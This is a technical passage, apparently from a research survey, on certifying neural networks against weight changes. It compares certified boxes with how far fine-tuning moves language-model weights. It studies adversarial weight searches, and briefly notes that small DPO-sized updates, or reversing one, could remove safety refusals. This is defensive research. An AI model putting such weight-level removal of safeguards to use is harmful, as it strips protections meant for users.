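Tsai and colleagues searched for harmful weight changes in all layers at once. In a digit classifier with four layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, the search reduced accuracy to 70.32 percent when each weight could move by up to 0.001, and to 19.01 percent when the limit was 0.005. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.001, it reduced the accuracy of a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers from 58.73 percent to 13.08 percent.

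Even a perfect verifier could therefore certify at most 13.08 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images over that box. The developer would need a smaller box, fewer free layers or a differently trained network to certify more images. These half-widths are absolute numbers, so we cannot compare them directly with ModelStar's percentages.

The harmful changes in the table from Weng and colleagues suggest that the proofs become looser the further the varying layer is from the output. For layer 7 of the MNIST network, the search found a harmful change of 0.042, which is 21,000 times the certified half-width. For layer 10, the harmful change is less than nine times the certified half-width. In each case, the true limit lies between the certified half-width and the harmful change.

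When only the output layer varies, Weng and colleagues' bound is exact for each image, so looseness in the bound cannot explain the ninefold gap. The search had to push chosen images into chosen wrong classes while preserving the network's answers on other images, which requires larger changes than the smallest harmful one. The chosen images may also have had larger margins than the images used to compute the certified figure.

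If the search overshoots by a similar factor in layer 7, a gap of more than 2,000-fold remains, and most of it probably comes from loose bounds. Weng and colleagues note that the certified half-widths and the harmful changes both shrink toward the input, and conclude that the earlier layers are more vulnerable. But between layers 10 and 7 on MNIST, the certified half-width shrinks more than 4,000-fold, and the harmful change less than twofold.

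### The smallest change that alters an answer

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, replace the search with a formula for changes to a single layer. Let z be the list of values that enter the layer, and let d be the change in the layer's sums that would produce a specified wrong output. For one input, the smallest weight change that achieves this is

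ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖²,

where ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of z. Each weight changes in proportion to the value it multiplies, because the same change has a greater effect on a larger value. The total Euclidean size of the change is ‖d‖/‖z‖. It is small when the layer's sums need to move only slightly or when the incoming values are large.

As an example, an output layer with two classes receives the values 1 and 2 and has a margin of 1. The scores tie if the correct one falls by 0.5 and the wrong one rises by 0.5. The formula does this by lowering the correct class's weights by 0.1 and 0.2 and raising the wrong class's weights by the same amounts. This change has a Euclidean size of about 0.316. Its largest entry is 0.2, so no box with a half-width of 0.2 or more is safe. The true limit for a box is lower, at 1/6, because changing all four weights by 1/6 in the same directions also produces a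 tie. The smallest Euclidean change therefore doesn't determine the limit for a box.

For several inputs, the formula uses the pseudoinverse of the matrix of incoming values, which generalizes division by z. One set of weight changes may not be able to produce all the specified outputs, in which case the formula gives the closest fit.

The result also assumes that the rest of the network is locally invertible, so that the desired output determines the sums needed in the varying layer. ReLU can break this assumption because it turns all negative numbers into zero. The formula finds the smallest change that produces one specified wrong output, but a different wrong output might need a smaller change. It therefore gives an upper limit on the size of the safe region but cannot certify that a region is safe.

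Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. Its activation function is leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, so it is invertible. For one point, the formula gave sizes of 0.421, 0.198, 0.151, 0.104 and 0.105 for layers one through five. They then trained each layer separately to make the network misclassify the point, while penalizing large changes. The smallest successful changes were 0.110 in the fourth layer and 0.112 in the fifth, just above the calculated values.

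A second theorem gives a lower limit, which is what a certificate needs. Let γ be the margin and L a Lipschitz constant, meaning that the Euclidean change in the output is never more than L times the Euclidean change in the weights. Misclassification then requires a weight change of at least

γ / (√2 · L).

In the example with two classes, L is the length of (1, 2), or about 2.236, and the lower limit is 0.316, which equals the smallest harmful change. The theorem's version for boxes also gives the true limit, which is 1/6.

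L is hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying a separate constant for each layer gives a bound that can grow exponentially with depth. Evans and Tanner avoid this growth in a ten-layer network. Because the network has no activation functions, they can multiply the later weight matrices together before measuring their combined effect. This accounts for the cancellation between positive and negative weights, which cruder bounds ignore. When they varied one layer at a time, the smallest changes they found by training followed the same trend as the lower limit and were much closer to it than the exponential worst case suggests.

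With ReLU layers, the combined effect changes as neurons switch on and off, so a valid L has to cover every weight setting in the region. For larger networks, Evans and Tanner estimate L at the current weights. The true value may be higher elsewhere in the region, so the estimate is not a sound certificate, though it is useful for comparing layers.

Their results give little reason to think that early layers are inherently thousands of times more fragile. In the five-layer network, the first layer needed a change four times as large as the last layer did. In the ten-layer network, the first layer needed the largest change. The required change dropped sharply at the second layer, rose gradually and fell again at the last. For the language model Phi-2, a linear approximation of the formula suggested that later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones.

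Zubair and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an earlier experiment, in which convolutional networks were more sensitive to random weight changes in their lower layers. Which layers are most sensitive probably depends on the network and on how one measures the change. For example, a layer with many weights can look robust when the change is measured by its Euclidean size but fragile when it is measured by the half-width of a box around the weights.

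## How do real fine-tuning steps compare with certified regions?

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. Researchers have mostly measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights of language models, whereas most certified half-widths come from small image classifiers. When both are expressed in the same unit, supervised fine-tuning of a recent open language model moved a typical weight about 50 times the half-width that Zubair and colleagues used for the first layer of their digit network. Reinforcement learning moved a typical weight by less than that half-width, but it changes almost every layer at once, and a network leaves a certified box if even one weight moves beyond its limit.

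The certification papers do not certify regions for the inner layers of a large language model, and the fine-tuning studies do not compute certified regions. The comparison therefore gives only orders of magnitude, and a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular update would keep a particular guarantee.

### How far the weights move

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Some researchers count DPO as reinforcement learning, although it does not need the model to write new answers.

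*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that individual weights usually changed by less than 0.002 in the supervised models studied. After continued pretraining, the changes quickly reached about 0.03. Like the half-width of a box, these figures describe changes in single weights, but they are typical limits, and some weights may have moved further.

Newer measurements mostly use the relative norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the original weights. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, computed it for models that developers had published after each stage of training. The two supervised stages of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, had relative norms of 0.15 and 0.16. The relative norms were between 0.0006 and 0.0015 for the reinforcement-learning stages of Olmo-3 and Tülu-3, and between 0.0004 and 0.0014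 for the DPO stages of Olmo-3, Tülu-3 and Zephyr. The supervised stages therefore had relative norms at least 100 times as large as the other stages did.

Much of this gap probably comes from the training settings. Shiromani also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 600 steps at three learning rates, which control the size of each step. Supervised training ended at relative norms of 0.0013, 0.006 and 0.037, and DPO at 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03. Supervised training moved the weights only about one to four times as far as DPO at the same learning rate. A supervised run of 10,000 steps at the middle rate reached 0.017, so training about 17 times as long moved the weights less than three times as far.

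Some papers report each weight's change relative to its own size, which is hard to compare with a box. *TopoTuner* (2026) covers three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, fully fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only 15 to 31 percent of the weights changed by more than 0.000001, yet the average relative change was 13 to 26 percent. Weights close to zero can dominate such an average. For example, a weight that moves from 0.00001 to 0.00011 changes by only 0.0001, but its relative change is 1,000 percent.

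### Converting both to the weight range

To compare these figures with certified half-widths, we can convert a relative norm to a share of the weight range, assuming that the layer's weights follow a normal distribution around zero:

1. The root-mean-square weight equals the standard deviation, σ.
2. The root-mean-square change is therefore the relative norm times σ.
3. In a matrix with a few million weights, the range is about 10σ.
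4. As a share of the range, the root-mean-square change is about a tenth of the relative norm.

Assuming a normal distribution is reasonable for many layers. *WaterSIC* (2026) compares the weight matrices of Llama-2-7B with the best-fitting normal distribution. For the feed-forward matrices and two of the four kinds of attention matrix, the cumulative distributions differ by less than one percentage point everywhere. However, a few outliers would barely affect this fit, and *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds extreme weights in the same model. They are mainly in one type of feed-forward matrix in the second layer and the last two, where the range of weights may be much more than 10σ.

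The table shows Shiromani's figures after the conversion, along with two half-widths from Zubair and colleagues and the effect of 8-bit rounding. The converted figures also assume that the change is spread across layers in proportion to their weights, because the relative norms are for whole models.

| Change or region | Relative norm | Share of weight range | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|---|
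| Supervised stages, Olmo-3 | 0.15–0.16 | about 1.5% | root-mean-square change |
| Supervised, 600 steps, learning rate 0.00005 | 0.037 | about 0.4% | root-mean-square change |
| Supervised, 600 steps, learning rate 0.000005 | 0.006 | about 0.06% | root-mean-square change |
| Supervised, 600 steps, learning rate 0.0000005 | 0.0013 | about 0.01% | root-mean-square change |
| Reinforcement-learning stages | 0.0006–0.0015 | about 0.006–0.015% | root-mean-square change |
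| DPO stages | 0.0004–0.0014 | about 0.004–0.014% | root-mean-square change |
| Digit network, first layer | – | 0.03% | limit for every weight |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | – | 0.01% | limit for every weight |
| Uniform 8-bit rounding | – | 0.2% | largest possible change |

A box's half-width limits the change in every weight, whereas the root-mean-square change is a kind of average over a layer. The largest change in a layer is always at least as big as the root-mean-square change, so an update with a root-mean-square change of 1.5 percent must fall outside a box with a half-width of 0.03 percent.

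An update can leave the certified region even if its root-mean-square change is below the half-width, but the root-mean-square change limits how many weights can be outside. If the relative norm is 0.001, the root-mean-square change is about 0.01 percent of the range. The squared change of a weight that moves more than 0.03 percent is at least nine times the average, so at most one weight in nine can have moved that far.

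Counts of individual weights lead to a similar conclusion. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports average absolute weights of 0.012 to 0.022 for five language models. Under the same assumptions, this gives ranges of about 0.16 to 0.27, so a half-width of 0.03 percent of the range would be between 0.00005 and 0.00008. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten models before and after reinforcement learning or a preference method such as DPO. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights moved by no more than 0.00001. If these models have similar ranges, at least that share of the weights stayed within the half-width.

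Yu and colleagues' older limit of 0.002 would be about 1 percent of such a range, and their figure of 0.03 for continued pretraining would be more than 10 percent.

### How many training steps fit inside a box?

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step separately. Adam keeps a running average of the weight's gradient, which sets the step's direction, and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. If the gradient is constant, the ratio has size 1, so the weight moves by the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's size.

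Suppose a layer has a weight range of 1 and a certified half-width of 0.03 percent of that range, or 0.0003. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight that always moves in the same direction reaches the edge of the certified region after 30 steps.

The figure of 30 steps assumes that each step equals the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky prove an upper bound on step size that depends on how quickly the two averages discount old gradients. With PyTorch's default settings, the bound is 10 times the learning rate. With the settings that several major language models use, it is about 1.41 times, which would shorten the 30 steps to about 21. The bound of 10 is loose, since even a gradient sequence designed to produce large steps reached only 6.57 times the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky expect the ratio to stay near 1 or below in ordinary training. The bound excludes weight decay, which pulls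 every weight toward zero and adds to the step.

A range of 1 is large for a language model. If the range is 0.2, the half-width is 0.00006, and training at the same learning rate covers that distance in six steps. Miahi and Belilovsky's reinforcement-learning runs used a learning rate of 0.000003, which would cover it in 20 steps. Their runs lasted for 400 steps.

Real gradients change direction, so most weights move much less than they would in a straight line. In Shiromani's 600-step supervised run at a learning rate of 0.000005, a weight that never turned back would have moved 0.003. The model's average absolute weight is 0.0145, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the measured relative norm of 0.006 means a root-mean-square change of about 0.00011, or 1/27 of the straight-line distance. If each step had gone up or down at random, the expected change would have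 been √600 × 0.000005, or about 0.00012. The match is partly luck, because runs at other learning rates fit less well, but a random walk is clearly a better guide here than a straight line.

In the example with a range of 1, a random walk takes about 900 steps before its typical distance reaches the 0.0003 limit. But the update leaves the box as soon as any one weight exceeds that limit. In a layer with 802,816 weights, such as the first layer of Zubair and colleagues' digit network, an average of four or five weights would exceed it after 50 random steps. A developer could clip these weights with little effect on the update. After 900 steps, clipping would affect about a third of the layer's weights.

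### Rounding as a yardstick

For comparison, rounding a weight to 8 bits moves it by up to about 0.2 percent of the range, and keeping the change within 0.03 percent takes 11 bits. The root-mean-square error of 8-bit rounding is about 0.11 percent of the range. This is at least seven times the typical change from the reinforcement-learning stages in the table, but less than a tenth of the change from the supervised stages.

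Many developers store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighboring values is 1/256 to 1/128 of the weight's size, and rounding moves a weight by at most half that gap. If the range is centered on zero, the largest weights are half the range in size, so rounding can move them by 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the range. Small weights move much less. Converting a whole matrix from 32-bit weights to bfloat16 produces a change with a relative norm of about 0.0015, as large as the largest of the reinforcement-learning updates.

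The spacing also means that a weight in a bfloat16 model cannot change by a very small amount. With a range of 1 and a half-width of 0.0003, any weight with a magnitude above about 0.077 leaves the box if its stored value changes at all. If the weights follow a normal distribution with a range of 10σ, this applies to about 44 percent of them. A developer who wants to use narrow limits would have to store the updated weights more precisely or accept that many of them cannot change.

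### Why many stored weights do not change

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. Training only the weights that had changed, with the rest frozen, produced almost the same model. They concluded that reinforcement learning changes a small subnetwork, mainly because it trains on answers to which the model already assigns high probability. In support of this explanation, supervised training on the model's own correct answers left about 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 percent unchanged.

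Their count treats changes of up to 0.00001 as zero, which considerably raises the share of weights counted as unchanged in some models. For Eurus-7b-kto, that share is 96 percent with this tolerance but 72 percent with a tolerance of 0.00000001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore used a test that detects any change in the stored bfloat16 value. Reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged in the models they examined, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 percent.

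Rounding explains most of the exact zeros. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each reinforcement-learning step, but about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values don't change. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in one direction to reach the next bfloat16 value. Most training programs keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps can add up. If a program stores only bfloat16 weights, small steps are lost to rounding. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) first trained models this way, and 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

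Zhu and colleagues agree that bfloat16 precision hides small weight changes, but argue that it cannot explain where the visible changes occur. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, with different data and methods, changed more of the same weights than expected by chance. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity of the updates disappeared. The two explanations are compatible because the data and the model influence how far each weight moves, while bfloat16 hides movements too small for it to represent.

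Sparse updates have a limited benefit for certification, because a single weight outside its limits puts the update outside the certified region, however many other weights are unchanged. If a developer knew beforehand which weights would change, the verifier could hold the others constant and allow those few to move further. For a neuron with 1,000 equal inputs, allowing only 200 weights to vary cuts the worst-case shift to one fifth at the same half-width. But the changed weights are only partly predictable. Mukherjee and colleagues found that they overlapped by about 60 percent between two runs that differed only in random seed, compared with 37 percent expected by chance.

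The changes are also spread across the network. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except the normalization layers, which barely changed. Certificates that allow weights to vary in only one or two layers therefore do not cover these updates, however small the changes are.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

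Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a model. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction s·B·A, where s is a number and B and A are thin matrices that training adjusts. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. The developer can add the correction to W after training, and it can still change every weight in W.

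Published measurements of LoRA are harder to compare with certified boxes. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports a shift of about 0.00003 in the weights of two 120-billion-weight models, measured after the models were converted for use. The shifts were similar in size, but the benchmark gains were not. More than half of the change was in the last third of the model, so a certificate limited to the final layer would not have covered it.

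*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) tracks the norm of B, which starts at zero, during training. In its experiments, reinforcement learning moved the LoRA weights faster than supervised fine-tuning did, the opposite of the order in Shiromani's published models. The change in W also depends on A, so these results cannot be converted directly to a percentage of the weight range.

A low-rank change to the weights can still be the worst case for a box. Adding 0.0003 to every weight in a matrix is a rank-one change. If the layer's inputs are all non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, this raises every neuron's sum by the largest amount that a box with a half-width of 0.0003 allows. A verifier could therefore take advantage of low rank only by certifying a region of low-rank changes, which would exclude most of the box.

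Full fine-tuning usually produces high-rank updates. Mukherjee and colleagues found average ranks above 99 percent of the maximum in four models. Altaf shows that such updates are more concentrated than their ranks suggest. In a supervised update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97 percent of the directions were at least 1 percent as strong as the strongest one, close to the 99.6 percent for random noise. But the strongest direction held 4.2 percent of the update's squared size, compared with 0.6 percent for noise. The update's stable rank, which is its total squared size divided by the squared size in its strongest direction, was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The updates combine a few strong directions with many weak ones, so neither a low-rank region nor random noise describes them well.

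### The direction of a change

Two updates of the same size can have very different effects. Shiromani measures this with leverage, which is the KL divergence that an update causes, divided by the average for random changes of the same size from the same starting point. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the model's predictions of the next word before and after a small change.

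Leverage was about 5 for the supervised stages of Olmo-3, about 400 to 1,500 for the reinforcement-learning stages, and about 400 to 23,000 for the DPO stages. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the size, so a random change would have to be about 20 to 150 times as large as a DPO update to alter the predictions as much. This explains how a reinforcement-learning update can matter even when it is smaller than the error from 8-bit rounding. A developer therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning is safe because the network passed a test with random noise of the same size.

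The effect of an update also depends on which weights are trained. In *Not How Many, But Which*, LoRA runs that trained random subsets of the weights moved them about as far as runs that trained carefully selected subsets, but hardly changed the model's behavior. Altaf found, however, that a random update as large as a post-training update could cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60 to 5 percent.

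Leaving a certified region therefore does not prove that an update is harmful. DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced, deletes a random 90 percent of the changes from fine-tuning and multiplies the rest by 10. A change of 0.002 becomes either 0 or 0.02. The Euclidean size of the whole update roughly triples, and the largest change to any single weight, which matters for a box-shaped region, can grow tenfold. Yu and colleagues found that this usually had little effect on the skills that the models had learned.

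That result does not hold for every update. Shiromani derives a formula for the damage from DARE, which is the divergence it causes relative to the divergence from the original update:

damage ≈ (1 − p) / (p · ρ),

where p is the share of changes kept and ρ compares the update with one that has the same sizes but random signs. For a reinforcement-learning stage with ρ = 474, keeping 10 percent of the changes gives a predicted damage of 1.9 percent, and Shiromani measured 2.0 percent. The supervised stages of Olmo-3 have ρ of about 3, so the formula gives a damage of about 3, well past the point where the method fails. An update's size alone would not have shown which of them could survive the deletion.

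### Small changes and safety behavior

Developers may want to certify safety behavior, such as refusing to help with an attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can quickly weaken language models' safeguards, even when the user has no harmful intent. They do not report how far the weights moved in those cases.

The DPO measurements give an indirect estimate of how small a harmful weight change can be. Mukherjee and colleagues list adherence to safety protocols among the uses of reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Suppose a DPO stage teaches a model to refuse certain requests that it used to answer. Subtracting the DPO update restores the earlier model exactly, so it would answer those requests again. This harmful change is the same size as the DPO update, which for the stages Shiromani measured would be a relative norm of only 0.0004 to 0.0014.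 Shiromani tested the models' predictions on web, chat, mathematics and code text, not their refusals, so the estimate applies to safety only if the DPO stage taught the safety behavior.

The same argument limits the size of any certified region. If the earlier model lacks the property, no sound method can certify a region around the new model that contains the earlier one. The DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B had 2,955 steps, with a learning rate that rose to 0.0000025 and then fell to zero, for a sum of about 0.0037. If no step moved a weight by more than its learning rate, every weight ended within 0.0037 of its starting value, and a box with that half-width around the final model contains the model from before DPO. For a weight range of 0.2, this limits the half-width of a certified box covering all layers to about 2 percent of the range. The true limit is probably much lower, because the measured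 relative norm of the weight change, 0.00085, means that a typical weight moved less than 0.01 percent of the range.

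## What can a classifier still learn inside a certified region?

Classifiers confined to a certified region learn best when each new task has its own outputs, and worst when every task adds classes to one shared list. Methods without guarantees show the same pattern, so the region only partly explains the difference. The experiments use simple networks, or small classifiers that take their inputs from a larger model with fixed weights.

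### Clipping during training

Clipping the weights to the box after every training step gives the same guarantee as clipping them once at the end, but it also lets the other weights compensate for one that has reached its limit.

Suppose the new task requires two weights to add up to 1. Both start at 0, and the box lets the first move by up to 0.1 and the second by up to 1. Training without limits raises both to 0.5. Clipping at the end then lowers the first to 0.1, so the sum is 0.6. If the developer clips after every step, the first weight stops at 0.1 while the second continues to 0.9, and the sum reaches 1.

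Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues clip after every step, as do Anisimov and colleagues in reinforcement learning.

### How tasks use up the room

With a sequence of tasks, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train freely on the first task and compute a box around the resulting weights.
2. Train on the next task inside that box.
3. Compute a second box around the new weights, within which the new task keeps its required accuracy.
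4. Keep only the overlap of the two boxes and return to step 2.

For example, the first box may let a weight vary from 0.40 to 0.60, and training on the second task may move it to 0.58. If the second task's box runs from 0.50 to 0.66, the overlap runs from 0.50 to 0.60. Training on the third task can then lower this weight by at most 0.08 or raise it by at most 0.02.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' algorithm stops and returns the current weights if the overlap is empty. But if the developer follows the four steps, the overlap always contains at least the current weights, because clipping keeps them in the old box and the new box contains them by definition. The overlap can be empty only if the boxes belong to networks that were trained separately.

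The procedure can fail in two other ways. The network may not reach the required accuracy on the new task anywhere in the old box, in which case the new task has no certified region. Or the overlap may become so narrow that training on later tasks can barely change the weights. The developer then has to reject the new task, accept a lower accuracy on an old one, or find a different box.

### Recomputing the region from stored examples

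A box is usually much smaller than the full set of safe weights, so safe values may lie beyond its edge. A developer who has kept examples from the old tasks can look for these values by computing a new box around the current weights. Suppose a property holds whenever a certain weight is between 0 and 10, but the verifier can only certify intervals of half-width 1. Starting from 5, the weight can move to 6, then to 7 after a second certification, and so on. Each box has its own proof, so the losses do not accumulate.

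In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' version, if accuracy on the new task is below a target, the algorithm draws 200 stored examples from each earlier task, computes a new box around the latest weights and resumes training. It does this at most one, three or seven times per task, depending on the setting. The target is 65 percent for handwritten digits and between 55 and 75 percent for photographs.

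The printed algorithm applies a single threshold to the pooled examples from all old tasks, although the paper's formula gives each task its own threshold. With a pooled threshold of 80 percent, one old task could have a certified accuracy of 100 percent and another 60 percent.

The algorithm also chooses and certifies the box on the same 200 examples, so the simple statistical guarantee described earlier does not apply unless the developer certifies the finished box on other stored examples. The developer cannot recompute if privacy rules require deleting the old data.

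### Three versions of the same test

Researchers often test continual learning by splitting one dataset into tasks. The ten digits in MNIST make five tasks of two digits each, which the network learns one after another. There are three versions of the test:

- In the task-incremental setting, the user tells the network which pair an image comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits.
- In the domain-incremental setting, the network gets no such hint but answers the same question in every task, such as whether the digit is odd or even.
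- In the class-incremental setting, the network gets no hint and has to choose among all the digits it has seen so far.

Average accuracy can be misleading in the class-incremental setting. After five tasks, a network scores about 20 percent if it classifies only the last pair of classes correctly, but also if it classifies the first pair perfectly and has learned nothing since.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* reports results for InterContiNet in all three settings. The table compares it with ordinary training and two common methods, neither of which sets a hard limit on forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep giving its old outputs while it learns from new data. The last column shows a network trained on all the tasks at once.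 Each figure is the average accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Dataset and setting | Ordinary training | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task | 96.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Digits, domain | 64.6 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 99.0 |
| Digits, class | 19.0 | 18.9 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
| Clothing, task | 92.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| Clothing, domain | 82.8 | 92.1 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 96.4 |
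| Clothing, class | 19.9 | 19.9 | 39.5 | 35.1 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10, task | 64.7 | 67.3 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 69.2 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, class | 15.6 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 82.7 |

InterContiNet did best in the task-incremental setting on digits and clothing. The paper suggests this is because each task has its own output layer, which the intervals from earlier tasks do not restrict. In the domain-incremental setting on clothing, a plain penalty on all weight changes did as well as InterContiNet.

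InterContiNet did worse on CIFAR-10, where the tests used AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Its accuracy was no better than ordinary training in the domain-incremental setting and 20 points below LwF in the task-incremental setting. These accuracies were measured at the centers of the intervals and are not guaranteed minimums. The guarantees apply to the training images and do not directly cover new ones.

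The paper uses AlexNet partly because most newer image classifiers include batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using running averages from the training data. New data can shift these averages and so change the network's outputs, even if every weight stays inside its interval. The paper suggests freezing the averages after the first task or using another kind of normalization.

### Digits and photographs in larger boxes

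Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran the same three tests with boxes from their search for large regions. In each of 100 runs on the digits, they paired a random odd digit with a random even one. The network had two convolutional layers, with 1,800 weights in total, and a fully connected output layer. All three layers could vary, so this experiment tests the method on a whole but very small network.

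Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot the accuracies and certified minimums but don't give the values. In the task-incremental setting, every method learned the new tasks and remembered the old ones. In the other two settings, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. They say their method is competitive with the baselines in both of these settings and better at preserving the first task in the domain-incremental one. The error bars show 80 percent confidence intervals, which are about a third narrower than the usual 95 percent intervals.

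In the class-incremental setting, a network trained on the first two digits learns to give the other eight very low scores, so its weights may have to move a long way before it predicts a new digit. To reduce this bias before the next task, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues feed the network random noise during training and penalize confident predictions on it.

Stored examples helped considerably. The developer could keep 1,000, 5,000 or 15,000 examples, and each buffer size was tested in 15 runs. With the largest buffer, the method did better in the class-incremental setting than A-GEM, an uncertified method that adjusts each update to avoid raising the average loss on stored examples. Stored examples also improved accuracy in the domain-incremental setting. But 15,000 images are a quarter of the MNIST training set, so this test is much easier than learning without the old data.

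The CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet18 image classifier that was trained on the first task and then frozen, except for a small classifier at the end. The box covers only that small classifier's weights. The main text describes it as the network's last linear layer, but the appendix describes a classifier with several layers. Freezing the rest of the network tightens the bounds and, if the running averages stay fixed, avoids the problem with batch normalization. However, later tasks have to use the features the network learned before it was frozen.

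According to the paper, the method was again competitive with the baselines over 15 runs. In the domain-incremental setting, where the task was to tell whether a photograph showed an animal, it was consistently more accurate than the baselines, but its certified minimum accuracy was below the accuracy measured for the baselines. All the methods did badly in the class-incremental setting, although the certified method preserved performance on the first task much better than the others.

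The main text describes assigning the ten CIFAR-10 classes to five pairs at random, but the appendix lists four chosen pairs of an animal and a vehicle, such as cat and truck. Those four pairs use all of the vehicle classes, so a fifth pair would contain two animals. In the domain-incremental setting, a classifier could get that pair right by always answering "animal."

### Classifiers on language-model features

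In the experiments that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call foundation model fine-tuning, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a single linear layer classifies the text from those numbers. Training changes only the linear layer's weights, and the certificate covers only those weights. If the provider replaces the embedding model, the certificate no longer applies.

In the first experiment, on hate speech, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used embeddings from five models, including OpenAI's 3-large, Voyage-3 and M2-BERT. For each model, they trained a linear layer on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, and computed boxes of weights that preserved the layer's macro-accuracy. They then trained the layer for one pass on each of five other datasets, clipping its weights to the boxes. Those datasets included Hatemoji, which tests hateful uses of emoji, and HateCheck,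 a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors.

Macro-accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class. If 90 percent of comments are harmless, a classifier that calls everything harmless has an accuracy of 90 percent but a macro-accuracy of 50 percent. The certified minimum macro-accuracy therefore has to be above 50 percent to rule out such a classifier. The statistical correction is also larger than for ordinary accuracy, because each example from the smaller class counts for more. With 9,000 harmless comments and 1,000 hateful ones, the correction at 99 percent confidence is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for ordinary accuracy.

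According to the paper, the certified minimums on Jigsaw were well above trivial levels and often guaranteed that the classifier kept substantial accuracy. On the new datasets, the constrained classifiers were sometimes slightly less accurate than the baseline and sometimes equal or better.

The second experiment started with a classifier that labels English texts as negative, neutral or positive. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated it for other languages using XLM-T, a collection of tweets in eight languages. With embeddings from Gemini, Voyage and OpenAI, they report accuracy comparable to or occasionally better than the baseline, and nontrivial guarantees for English.

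These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the constraint. The baselines use EWC with M2-BERT embeddings for hate speech and Voyage-3 embeddings for sentiment. If a constrained classifier with OpenAI's embeddings beats the M2-BERT baseline, the reason may be better embeddings. A clearer test would train the same linear layer on the same embeddings with and without the box.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) updates a language model's own weights, but it guarantees only that they stay within a set that produces the same released 4-bit file. The file that others have tested therefore doesn't change, but the updated model may behave differently. The paper measures learning and forgetting but doesn't prove limits on them.

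### Why interval bounds are exact for a linear classifier

The language experiments test the method where its bounds are tightest. For one fixed text, a linear classifier works like the output layer of a network whose other layers are frozen, where the bound on the margin between two classes is exact. The bounds are still exact with more than two classes because no two classes share a weight, so a single weight vector in the box can minimize the correct class's score and maximize every other score at the same time.

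If each weight can move by up to ε, the margin falls by at most 2ε times the sum of the features' absolute values. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers of equal size and a Euclidean length of 1. The sum is then about 31.6, so a text with a margin of 1 keeps its label for every ε below about 0.016.

Certified accuracy over a whole dataset can still be too low, because the worst weights differ from text to text.

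With a hidden layer, the bounds may no longer be exact even for one input, because several scores can depend on the same weights. So good results with a linear layer do not show that useful boxes exist for the inner layers of a language model. The digit network is better evidence for deeper models, but it has only three layers of weights.

### Checking the network after the update

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, restrict the values of neurons instead of weights. "Regression" here means, as in software engineering, that an update breaks something that used to work. For each property, a verifier records lower and upper limits for every neuron over a set of inputs. These limits form a certificate that the property holds for the original network.

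Retraining then has four parts:

1. The method draws a few random inputs from the set that each certificate covers, labels them with the old network and adds them to the training data.
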